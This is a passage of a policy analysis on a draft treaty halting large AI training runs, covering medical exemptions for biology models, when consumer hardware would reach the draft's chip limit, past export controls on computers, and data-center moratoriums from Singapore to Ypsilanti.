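Scientists could keep using all six models, because the draft restricts training rather than use. Running them takes little hardware. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 predicts the shape of a protein of 1,024 amino acids in 15.8 seconds on one H100. A laboratory could hold up to 16 H100s without monitoring, enough to predict the shapes of about 87,000 such proteins a day.

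Adapting a model to a particular task would rarely need approval either. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that developers had built 253 of 1,196 recent biology models by further training an existing one. Further training the largest ESMC on a million proteins of 300 amino acids, with ten passes through the set, would take about 10²⁰ FLOP by the factor-of-six rule. That is a hundredth of the approval threshold, and 16 H100s could do it in a couple of hours.

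The ban would therefore mainly affect attempts to build larger models from scratch. The developers of ESM3 could have complied by training it 7% less, while Evo 2 would have had to shrink by more than half. Whether larger models are worth building is disputed. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* shows that ESMC learned more about protein structure as its training compute grew, with no sign of diminishing returns up to the largest version. Epoch AI's analysts think biology as a whole lacks good data more than it lacks compute. Both could be right, since protein sequences are plentiful while measurements of what drugs do in the body are scarce.

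More models could also exceed the ban's compute limit as training runs grow. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the most heavily trained specialized models, such as AlphaFold, has recently grown about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to AlphaFold 3 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three to four years, but the growth estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold a year.

### Getting a medical exemption

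A team that wanted to train a model like Evo 2 would have to ask the draft's technical body for an exemption, which the United States or China could veto. None of the body's planned divisions covers medicine or biology, though the Director-General could create one. A team planning a model the size of ESMC would need only the inspectors' ordinary approval, but the draft sets no deadline for giving it.

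The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is somewhat more favorable to applicants. If officials don't respond within 30 days, a training run below the ban's threshold may go ahead. But they can extend the period as often as they like, and an applicant's only remedy is to appeal to the agency's director or its Executive Council. A carve-out needs the votes of ten of the Council's 15 members, so no single country could block it. The draft also sets no deadline for deciding on a carve-out.

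Approval could plausibly take a month for a model similar to one that officials had already accepted, and a year or more if governments first had to agree on a new exemption. Cancer drugs take an average of 10.8 years to go through three phases of trials, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, so a single year's wait is short by comparison. But if each new generation of models had to wait a year, the delays would add up.

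Many protein models are trained on public collections such as the Protein Data Bank, so their developers would lose nothing by showing inspectors the data. But a drug company that trains on its own unpublished test results would have to show them to officials from two governments, one of which might favor a competitor. Evo 2 doesn't use the standard transformer design, so if the whitelist of approved techniques had covered only transformers, its developers would have needed the list changed before they could train it.

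The hardest question for officials would be whether a model is specialized at all. ESMC is a transformer, like a chatbot, and it learns by filling in missing amino acids in a protein, much as some language models fill in missing words. An inspector could learn little from the code and would have to look at the training data.

The share of biological data in a model's training set is an unreliable guide to whether the model should get a medical exemption. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10²³ operations, while the threshold for other models was 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that a language model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically reads about ten trillion tokens, so its developer could include every known protein sequence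 and still have mostly text, which would keep the model below the reporting threshold. The order gave developers a reason to keep the biological share low, whereas a medical exemption would give them a reason to raise it, and a company could pad a general model with biology data to qualify.

Officials could look instead at what a model can produce. Evo 2 produces only DNA sequences, so nobody could use it to write software or run a business. The test would work less well for medical models that need language, such as one that reads a scan together with a doctor's letter. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by ability than by compute, but they see no way to judge ability before training. Their draft lets officials examine a model partway through training and pause the run if they find worrying abilities, which would help in borderline cases.

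### Should the exemption be generous?

Those who want a generous exemption can argue that a protein model brings superintelligence no closer, however much compute it used. The thresholds in the MIRI draft reflect experience with language models, whose general abilities grow with training. Large biology runs are also rare enough to supervise one by one. Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only a small subset of its 1,196 models, but those estimates ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the top of that range costs several million dollars, so two or three inspectors per run would be a small expense.

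Biosecurity is a reason for caution that is separate from superintelligence. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some biology tools could make deadlier attacks possible by extending what science can do. In an experiment described by Info Data, Brian Hie and colleagues used earlier versions of the Evo model to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 genomes they tested, 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses are harmless to people and far simpler than human pathogens, but the experiment showed that a model can write a complete working genome.

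Epoch AI found documented safeguards against misuse in only 1.4% of biology models other than the leading chatbots. Evo 2's developers left certain sequences from dangerous viruses out of its training data, but anyone can download the model and train it further on those sequences.

Refusing exemptions would do little about this danger, because compute is a poor measure of it. GovAI calls it an open question how well a biology tool's training compute indicates its risk. A small model trained on dangerous viruses could stay below 10²² FLOP and need no approval, while a huge model of harmless enzymes would be illegal. Negotiators could allow generous amounts of training compute but set strict limits on the training data. *Genome-Factory* (2025), which describes free software for adapting genome models, suggests suitable conditions, including screening the sequences that users request, listing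 forbidden sequences, and logging access. Biosecurity officials might want to impose these conditions on small models too, with or without a halt.

### What AI has done for new drugs so far

Drug candidates go through three main phases of human trials. Phase I mostly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work, and Phase III confirms the result in many more patients. In a 2024 analysis summarized by *Redefining drug discovery*, Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 molecules discovered with AI that had finished Phase I by the end of 2023. Of these, 21 (about 88%) succeeded, compared with 40 to 65% of drugs in the past. In Phase II, where the sample was even smaller, about 40% succeeded, which is the usual rate.

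The Phase I result probably isn't due to chance, since even with only 24 molecules the true rate is likely between 69 and 96%. If the rates held up, about 35% of AI-discovered molecules would pass both phases, compared with 16 to 26% of others. But AI may not explain all of the difference. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, observe that most AI projects pursue well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies supplied much of the data themselves and that some call a drug "AI-discovered" when AI helped with only one step.

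Several prominent drug candidates have failed. Sumitomo and the British company Exscientia dropped DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after Phase I despite its good safety record. Recursion reported limited benefit from its drug REC-994, and BenevolentAI laid off 30% of its staff after its lead drug disappointed, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the design of rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease and the best-known success of this kind. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the company went from choosing a target to a refined molecule in about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients at 21 Chinese hospitals and clinics, patients tolerated the drug well and their lung capacity improved more at higher doses, but the trial was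 too small to settle whether the drug works.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, has much stronger evidence. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports two Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, 71% and 69% of those taking it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% and 13% on a placebo and 32% and 30% on an older pill, apremilast. In June 2026 it also beat Sotyktu, a rival that works the same way, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

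Calling zasocitinib an AI-discovered drug, as people often do, is generous. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics developed it using software from Schrödinger, a firm known for free-energy calculations of the kind described above. Chemists could keep using that method during a halt on hardware under the 16-chip limit, though the calculations would take longer.

Larger biology models might one day help in Phase II trials, where AI-discovered drugs do no better than others. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the usual Phase II success rate by noting that a well-made molecule still fails if its target doesn't drive the disease. Choosing better targets requires knowing which genes matter, and Info Data reports that university groups already use Evo 2 to predict the risk of Alzheimer's disease. No trial has yet tested a drug whose target came from a model as large as Evo 2, so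 there is no measured benefit from which to estimate the loss from banning its successors.

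## How long would home computers, phones and games consoles stay exempt?

No single device that people buy for home use comes close to the 16-chip limit today. But the limit would eventually reach home devices, because gaming cards get faster and because better algorithms let a small machine train a model that once needed a large one. A single gaming card would take ten years or more to reach the 16-chip limit. Better algorithms are the bigger problem, because at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, officials would have to lower the limit to the level of one gaming card in a little over three years.

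### Today's devices in H100-equivalents

Under the draft's formula, speed in trillions of operations per second times bits per operation, an H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card of its 2025 generation, performs about 838 trillion FP8 operations per second, so it scores about 6,700, or 0.42 of an H100. The table applies the same formula to other devices, using each one's highest score:

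| Device | Speed, trillion operations per second | Score | H100-equivalents | Number that adds up to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 990 (16-bit) | 15,840 | 1 | 16 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 838 (8-bit) | 6,700 | 0.42 | about 38 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 661 (8-bit) | 5,300 | 0.33 | about 48 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 300 (8-bit) | 2,400 | 0.15 | about 106 |
| PlayStation 5 | 21 (16-bit) | 330 | 0.02 | about 770 |
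| iPhone 16 Pro | 35 (assumed 8-bit) | 280 | 0.018 | about 900 |

The phone's figure covers only its neural processing unit, the part of the chip that runs AI features. The draft's definition of AI chips explicitly includes such units, but only in chips designed primarily for AI, so a phone's main processor would probably not count. If it did, a warehouse holding a thousand new iPhones would be a covered cluster, because the draft counts chips in the same place together.

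Sixteen H100s, enough to reach the limit, cost about $500,000. Thirty-eight RTX 5090 gaming cards would also reach it, and at their launch price of about $2,000 each they would cost about $76,000, which a small animation studio could afford. They would draw about 22 kilowatts at full load, so few people would run them at home.

The formula measures these cards' usefulness for AI fairly accurately. It rates an H100 at 2.4 times an RTX 5090. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that data-center GPUs would be about three times faster than gaming cards at training large models in 2025. The report describes the gaming cards' software, shape and warranty terms as awkward for data centers, but suggests that a determined engineering team could manage.

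The website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests a tighter limit of perhaps eight unmonitored H100s per person, which would allow eighteen RTX 5090s. It concedes that "something would be lost", but argues that hampering a few people's projects is much better than setting the limit too high.

### If cards keep getting faster

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay defending chip controls, puts the yearly fall in the price of a chip's computing power at 30%. A gamer who spends the same amount each time would then get about 43% more speed each year, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43. A top gaming card has to become about 38 times faster to reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which takes about ten years at that rate. If the trend holds, it would pass the limit around 2035.

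That is probably too early, because the trend is for AI chips. IAPS expects the training gap between data-center and gaming cards to widen from about threefold in 2025 to fivefold in 2035. NVIDIA's gaming cards have also improved more slowly. The top card's score under the draft's formula has grown by about 28% a year since 2020, when the RTX 3090 scored about 2,300, but by only 11% a year between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090.

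| Yearly growth in speed | Where the rate comes from | Years until one gaming card reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | Falling price of chip speed | 10 |
| 36% | The same, less the widening gap that IAPS expects | 12 |
| 28% | NVIDIA's top gaming cards, 2020 to 2025 | 15 |
| 20% | Earlier illustration, without a halt | 20 |
| 11% | The latest generation of cards alone | 34 |
| 10% | Earlier illustration, under a halt | 38 |

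If computing performance grew 28% a year, successors to the PlayStation 5 Pro would take about 19 years to reach the limit, and phones about 27. Several machines together would reach it sooner. After five years, eleven gaming cards in one building would exceed the limit, so a small film studio or a school computer lab could become a covered cluster in the early 2030s.

The draft's restrictions on chip research would slow this growth, perhaps enough to keep single cards exempt for a whole thirty-year halt, but gamers would get worse cards than they would without the restrictions. If officials instead let cards improve and raised the limit to match, they would allow larger unmonitored training runs.

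### If algorithms keep improving

Sixteen H100s need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite a trend of algorithms becoming three times more efficient each year. If that continued, then a year after the agreement the same chips could train a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start in about eight months. To restore the two-year delay, officials would have to cut the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5.3, and a year later to 1.8. The limit would reach one H100 about two and a half years after the agreement, because 3 to the power of 2.5 is about 16.

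How fast algorithms improve is uncertain, and it makes a large difference to how long the exemption would last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then used that scale to estimate the rate. Its estimates were higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

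In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) suggest that algorithmic efficiency improves much more slowly on small computers. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main inventions of that period and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions described in the literature added less than another tenfold, so the total gain at small scale was less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

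Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced, needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy quality target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, the transformer's advantage keeps growing with the size of the training run.

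| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years until the limit must fall to one H100 | To one RTX 5090 | To one PlayStation 5 Pro | To one phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.6 | 8.7 | 11 | 16 |
| 2-fold | 4 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.5 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The right rate for a home computer probably lies between the slowest rate and the usual ones. The slowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues' models, which had at most 29 million parameters. One RTX 5090, busy half the time, could do 10²² FLOP in about nine months, enough to train a model hundreds of times larger. The table leaves out faster cards, which matter less. Adding 28% yearly growth in card speed to threefold progress in algorithms a year brings the date for a single RTX 5090 forward from 3.3 years to 2.7.

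The numbers also assume that nobody should be able to secretly train a model better than a 10²⁴ FLOP model of 2025. If the danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP instead, every entry in the threefold row would increase by about four years. The formula also ignores memory limits, which offer some protection because an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes to the H100's 80, and a large model doesn't fit on one card.

### Why the drafters chose to ban research

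Scher and colleagues' first argument for restricting AI research is the threefold trend, because a shrinking limit would eventually reach home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". The research ban is therefore partly a way to protect home computers. It would affect far fewer people than monitoring home computers would, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to push the most advanced AI forward.

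Their second argument is that progress can come in sudden jumps. By the estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. A jump of that size during a halt would mean lowering the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 2.2, with little warning. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this worry, even though the rate of progress they found at small scale is slow. By their extrapolation, the transformer and one change in how developers balance model size against training data account for most of the gains they could explain, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular year.

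The third argument is that some future kind of AI may need far less computation than today's neural networks. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that even if nobody could build new large models, researchers could learn something about how intelligence works from existing language models and use it to invent more efficient algorithms. No chip limit would prevent this, however low it was set.

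### What if the ban fails?

A research ban that only partly failed could still put home computers at risk. If cards got no faster, algorithms could improve by at most about 13% a year for one RTX 5090 to stay below a shrinking limit for thirty years. If cards became 10% faster each year, that maximum would fall to less than 3%. For a phone, the corresponding figures are 25% and 14%. Published estimates of past algorithmic progress range from 50% to 500% a year, so the ban would have to stop nearly all of it.

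That gives critics a strong objection. Research on algorithms needs few machines, and Gundlach and colleagues' models were small enough to train on a gaming card. Someone working at home could find an improvement and publish it anonymously, and copies would spread. Governments that had promised never to monitor home computers would then have to break the promise or accept a risk they had called intolerable. On this view, a halt that starts with data centers would eventually extend to home computers.

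Supporters can reply that the past rate of progress came from an industry that spent billions of dollars and had thousands of full-time researchers and huge clusters for testing ideas. Hobbyists would be much slower, especially since a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Governments that kept the ban in force could also watch for gradual progress. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors evaluate the mid-sized models that the draft allows, which would show whether banned methods were leaking.

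The reply is more convincing about phones than about desktop computers, because desktops have a smaller margin. Even for desktops, governments would have options short of watching what people do. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one in Plan A, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could assemble that many in secret. Under the plan, if world output of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, as it would in the mid-2030s at current growth, governments could cap production with tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or both.

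Plan A's margin is much wider than the MIRI draft's because it guards against much larger training runs. The draft's ban threshold is 1/500 the size of the largest runs of 2025, so on that basis a run at the threshold would take about one device in 5,000 to 10,000. Linking so many devices would still be very inefficient. Astral Codex Ten notes that the largest successful training run spread over separate sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that it used AI chips. If frontier scale is taken as the size of the largest 2025 runs, though, that run reached half the draft's ban threshold.

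Redesigning chips may be difficult because drawing a game and training a neural network both rely on multiplying large tables of numbers. NVIDIA tried something similar in 2021, when it added a limiter to several gaming cards that halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally disabled the limiter on one card by releasing a test version of its software, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that defeated it on nearly all the others. A limit built into the circuits would last longer than one in software, but it would apply only to cards made after the redesign, and millions of older ones would stay in use for years.

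### What earlier speed limits did to consumer hardware

Computers have repeatedly outgrown the fixed speed limits in export law. In the 1990s the United States rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a license to sell fast ones to certain countries. In January 1996 it set the limit for civilian buyers in about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India, at 7,000 MTOPS. The government raised that limit five times in six years, to 12,300, 20,000, 28,000, 85,000 and then 190,000 in January 2002. Each time, ordinary business computers were close to the old limit or already past it.

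Congress had added a stricter rule in 1997, which required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, so that officials could object. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released at the end of August 1999, exceeded that threshold. President Clinton had announced in July that the threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law gave Congress 180 days to review the change, so it took effect only in January 2000. The rule therefore covered a mass-market computer for about five months, even though the government had decided to exempt it before Apple put it on sale.

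Japan's trade ministry applied export controls to Sony's PlayStation 2 games console in April 2000, a month after it went on sale there, because officials thought its graphics were fast enough to help guide a missile. According to press reports, anyone sending more than 50,000 yen's worth abroad needed a permit. One console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveler could take one without a permit, but a dealer shipping several needed one. Sony still launched the console in the United States in October and in Europe in November. The restriction hardly affected players, because officials could license exports without changing the rule.

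The closest parallel is the US rule of October 2023 on sales of AI chips to China, which uses the same scoring formula as the MIRI draft. It set a threshold of 4,800 for chips of any kind, and the RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, so the card needed a license. IAPS explains that gaming cards could qualify for an exception at the government's discretion because NVIDIA didn't design or market them for data centers, but NVIDIA stopped selling the card in China anyway. At the end of December, after Chinese buyers had waited a little over two months, it introduced the RTX 4090 D, which had about a tenth fewer processing cores and scored about 4,700. NVIDIA said the new card was about 5% slower in games.

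The US government did not raise that threshold for gamers, so the problem returned with the next generation. NVIDIA made a version of the RTX 5090 for China that kept all the processing cores but cut the AI speed by about 29%, and most games ran as fast as before. This is some evidence that a manufacturer can modestly reduce a card's usefulness for AI without spoiling it for games. Cutting a card from 0.42 H100-equivalents to a tenth of that would be a much larger change.

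IAPS recommends that the United States keep its distinction between data-center and gaming chips for now, because chip designers find ways around precise technical definitions. A halt could exempt gaming chips in the same way, which would spare gamers and studios completely but leave a large gap in enforcement. IAPS estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 quickly. The MIRI draft is meant to stop training runs a tenth the size of GPT-4's.

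In the 1990s, officials could fix their mistakes by raising the limit. They wanted to keep a lead over other countries' armies, and they could do so as long as the limit rose along with the fastest computers. A halt based on a fixed level of danger leaves much less room for this. If algorithms improved, officials would have to lower the limit while ordinary graphics cards were getting faster. Under the MIRI draft, any lasting change in either direction would need the consent of both the United States and China.

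## What do limits on data centers do to other online services?

Much of what a phone does happens in a data center, so exempting home devices from a halt wouldn't protect their owners from limits on data centers. When someone pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request to the card network's computers, which pass it to the customer's bank. The bank checks the balance, looks for signs of fraud, and replies within a second or two. Data centers also store family photos and email, stream films, run payroll and accounting software, and host tax websites and hospital booking systems.

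AI uses a minority of data centers' electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. Servers with accelerators, which mostly run AI, accounted for about 15% of that. This share leaves out the power used to cool those servers and includes some servers that do scientific or graphics work. The agency expected electricity use to grow by 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% a year for ordinary ones. If everything else in a data center also grew by 9%, AI's share would be about 20% in 2026. The share is higher in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report to Congress estimated that AI servers used about 40 of the 176 terawatt-hours that data centers consumed in 2023, or 23%.

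The MIRI draft limits chips but lets ordinary data centers grow. Some politicians and officials have limited data centers directly, mostly to protect electricity supplies, water and land. Their rules are the best available evidence of how such limits affect other online services.

### Why a limit in megawatts can't separate these uses

Most of these rules set a threshold in megawatts, because a utility knows how much power a building will need before construction. But power use doesn't show what the servers are doing. Twenty megawatts could run a bank's computers, a video archive, a weather model or a language model. Many data centers also rent space to dozens of customers, so even the owner may not know what each one runs.

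Power density is a better clue to whether a data center runs AI, but it can misclassify scientific supercomputers. A typical rack of ordinary servers draws under 10 kilowatts, while a rack of 2025 AI chips can draw more than 120, so an inspector could often distinguish an AI hall from a hall full of web servers. But each cabinet of Frontier, a supercomputer used for physics, draws about 300 kilowatts, so a rule based on density would treat it as an AI system.

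Research supercomputers are large enough for the choice of line to matter. The table compares several machines, and the planned Michigan center described below, with the 20- and 50-megawatt lines in the American proposals. The figures for machines are their approximate draw during the TOP500 test, without cooling:

| Machine or site | Power, megawatts | Over 20? | Over 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 16 | No | No |
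| Frontier, United States | 25 | Yes | No |
| El Capitan, United States | 30 | Yes | No |
| LineShine, China | at least 35 | Yes | No |
| Aurora, United States | 39 | Yes | No |
| Michigan computing center at opening | 50 | Yes | At the line |
| Michigan computing center when complete | 100 | Yes | Yes |

A 50-megawatt threshold would spare every machine in the table if it applied to individual machines, but it could cover the sites that house them. Livermore raised the capacity of its main computing complex to 85 megawatts to make room for El Capitan, so a threshold based on how much power a site can draw would cover that complex unless research were exempt.

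The same megawatt limits are far too loose to stop AI training by themselves. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so a site just under 20 megawatts could hold about 13,000 of them. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, they would reach its ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would draw about 24 kilowatts, far less than a supermarket uses. A power limit low enough to stop training would therefore cover almost every commercial building.

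### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Singapore stopped releasing state land for new data centers in 2019 and stopped their development on state land already in use. Data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. Existing sites kept running, and companies could finish already approved projects, but the pause applied equally to a bank's data center and a video company's. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 and then let companies compete for a small amount of new capacity. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders, which had to meet strict energy efficiency standards.

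The remaining space became scarce and expensive. The property firm CBRE put vacancy in Singapore below 2% in its *Global Data Center Trends 2023*. Renting enough space for 250 to 500 kilowatts of equipment cost $300 to $450 per kilowatt per month there, the highest price in the survey, compared with $115 to $125 in Chicago. Housing a server that draws half a kilowatt would cost roughly $90 to $170 more a month in Singapore than in Chicago, or 9 to 17 cents per user if it served a thousand people. The pause can't explain the whole gap, since land and electricity were already expensive in Singapore.

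After Singapore paused new data centers, builders moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data center capacity there in 2021 and more than 1,300 in 2024, including sites under construction or planned. Low land prices and the AI boom also attracted builders, so the pause explains only part of the growth. By 2024 Johor had also begun rejecting applications because of the power and water the data centers would use.

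In Dublin the restriction came from the electricity grid. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the network companies to judge each new data center by whether its region was short of power, whether it could supply its own electricity, and whether it could cut its use on request. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, then indicated that new data centers in the Dublin area were unlikely to get connections before 2028. Operators with existing contracts could still expand up to the power they had been promised, so data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity kept rising, from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. In December 2025 the regulator replaced case-by-case assessment with a rule that new sites must provide generation or storage to match their demand.

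Ireland's power shortage seems to have affected some cloud customers. The Register's *Irish power crunch could be prompting AWS to ration compute resources* reported that customers couldn't start all the machines they wanted in Amazon's Irish data centers, and that Amazon pointed them to other European sites. This evidence comes from customers, and Amazon could have run short of machines for reasons other than power. The effect on Google is clearer, because in August 2024 the local council refused its application for another data center in Dublin, citing the lack of grid capacity.

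Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer halted new data centers for a year from July 2019 while they wrote rules on where to put them. The pause ended with plans that confined new sites to certain districts and limited their electricity. Projects that already had permits went ahead. Because a data center takes two years or more to plan and build, buildings approved earlier kept opening throughout the pause, so it could hardly have affected vacancy or rents at the time.

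Later figures don't settle whether Amsterdam's pause raised rents. CBRE reported that rents there rose by nearly a fifth in the year to early 2025, but they rose about as fast in Northern Virginia, where there was no pause. As for relocation, Meta proposed a giant data center in Zeewolde, about 50 kilometers east of Amsterdam, and dropped it in 2022 after strong opposition. The national government responded by limiting sites of more than 70 megawatts and ten hectares to two areas in the north of the country.

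Payments, email and public services did not visibly break down in any of the three cases. Existing data centers kept operating, and much of the growth could go elsewhere. The measured effects were higher rents, less choice of location, and delays for companies that needed to be in a particular city.

### American pauses in 2026

Local governments in the United States have gone further. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. It calls a moratorium a "blunt policy instrument" and points out that governments use them for different purposes. The state and federal measures set explicit power lines or would apply much more widely:

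| Measure | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Executive Order 62 | State environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | In force since July 14 for up to a year |
| New York, Responsible Data Center Development Act | State permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more, for a year | Legislature passed it June 4; governor has until the end of the year to act |
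| Maine bill | Sites of 20 megawatts or more | Passed in April, then vetoed |
| Federal moratorium bill | New data centers nationwide | Introduced in both chambers, not law |

Governor Kathy Hochul's order pausing large data centers in New York applies to any facility that uses or could use 50 megawatts, whatever runs inside. It exempts sites used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reports that, according to her office, the exempt sites typically use less electricity anyway. Banks, cloud companies and video services get no exemption, so a payments company planning a 60-megawatt site would have to wait alongside AI developers.

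The order is narrower than a ban on building because it doesn't affect state permits already issued, or federal and local permits, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. New York had 148 data centers early in 2026 and only six more in planning, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). But companies had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts of data centers to the grid, most of which may never be built. The order will probably delay a 500-megawatt site in Genesee County, in western New York. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, said a twelve-month wait would encourage companies to invest elsewhere, according to WXXI's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

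A lower power threshold would cover more companies that have nothing to do with AI. The New York legislature's bill would last one year, like Governor Hochul's order, but would start at 20 megawatts (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). Hochul had not ruled out signing the bill when she issued her order.

The federal bill is the only one of these measures with an aim close to that of an AI halt. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on March 25, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical one in the House on June 24. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the bill is meant to stop construction until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", so the stoppage would have no set end date. Both versions look very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when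 they would lapse.

Lawsuits have already shortened some local data center pauses. Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt one, and a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The commissioners withdrew the pause two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped its case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. Developers are also suing Chatham County in North Carolina and Imperial County in California.

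A 2025 Texas law sets conditions on connecting new loads of 75 megawatts or more to the grid and lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Such a rule keeps large data centers from endangering other users' power supply without preventing anyone from building them.

### The Ypsilanti dispute

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, plan to build a $1.25 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township, near the university's Ann Arbor campus. Local limits on data centers there have directly affected this research facility.

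The University of Michigan says the planned supercomputing center in Ypsilanti Township would have two buildings. Los Alamos would use one of 240,000 square feet, partly for classified work, and university researchers would use one of about 50,000 square feet for unclassified research in fields such as medicine, energy and climate science. Los Alamos says its own work would include modeling wildfires and disease, as well as checking the existing nuclear stockpile without test explosions. Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon at the university, told FOX 2 in *UM approves $1.25B supercomputing center in Ypsilanti Township* that his laboratory studies only brain tumors because it lacks the computing power to extend its work to all cancers.

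The university bought 20 acres in the township in 2024, and township officials say it first described a modest project to them. They learned in July 2025 that it planned two large computing centers, one of them linked to Los Alamos, according to *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium* (LeClaire, 2026). By then the university's governing board had approved buying 124 more acres beside the Huron River. In August 2025 the township board asked the university to build near the old Willow Run industrial site instead. After months of study, the university rejected that site because of contaminated ground and complicated property rights. It completed the riverside purchase in March 2026, and a vice-president told the township supervisor, Brenda Stumbo, by text message.

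Michigan law gave the township little leverage, because a public university is exempt from local zoning and building rules and pays no property tax. On March 31 the board formally opposed the center anywhere in the township, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*. It then turned to the services the center would need. On April 22 the local water utility, on which Stumbo and another township official sit as commissioners, stopped providing or promising water and sewer service to data centers for 12 months. The ban covers "high-performance computational centers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* (2026). In August the township imposed a 180-day pause on major electrical infrastructure that also names such centers, as Tom's Hardware's *Michigan township combats nuclear weapons data center* reports.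 The center needs its own substation, which would be operated by DTE, a utility that doesn't share the university's exemption.

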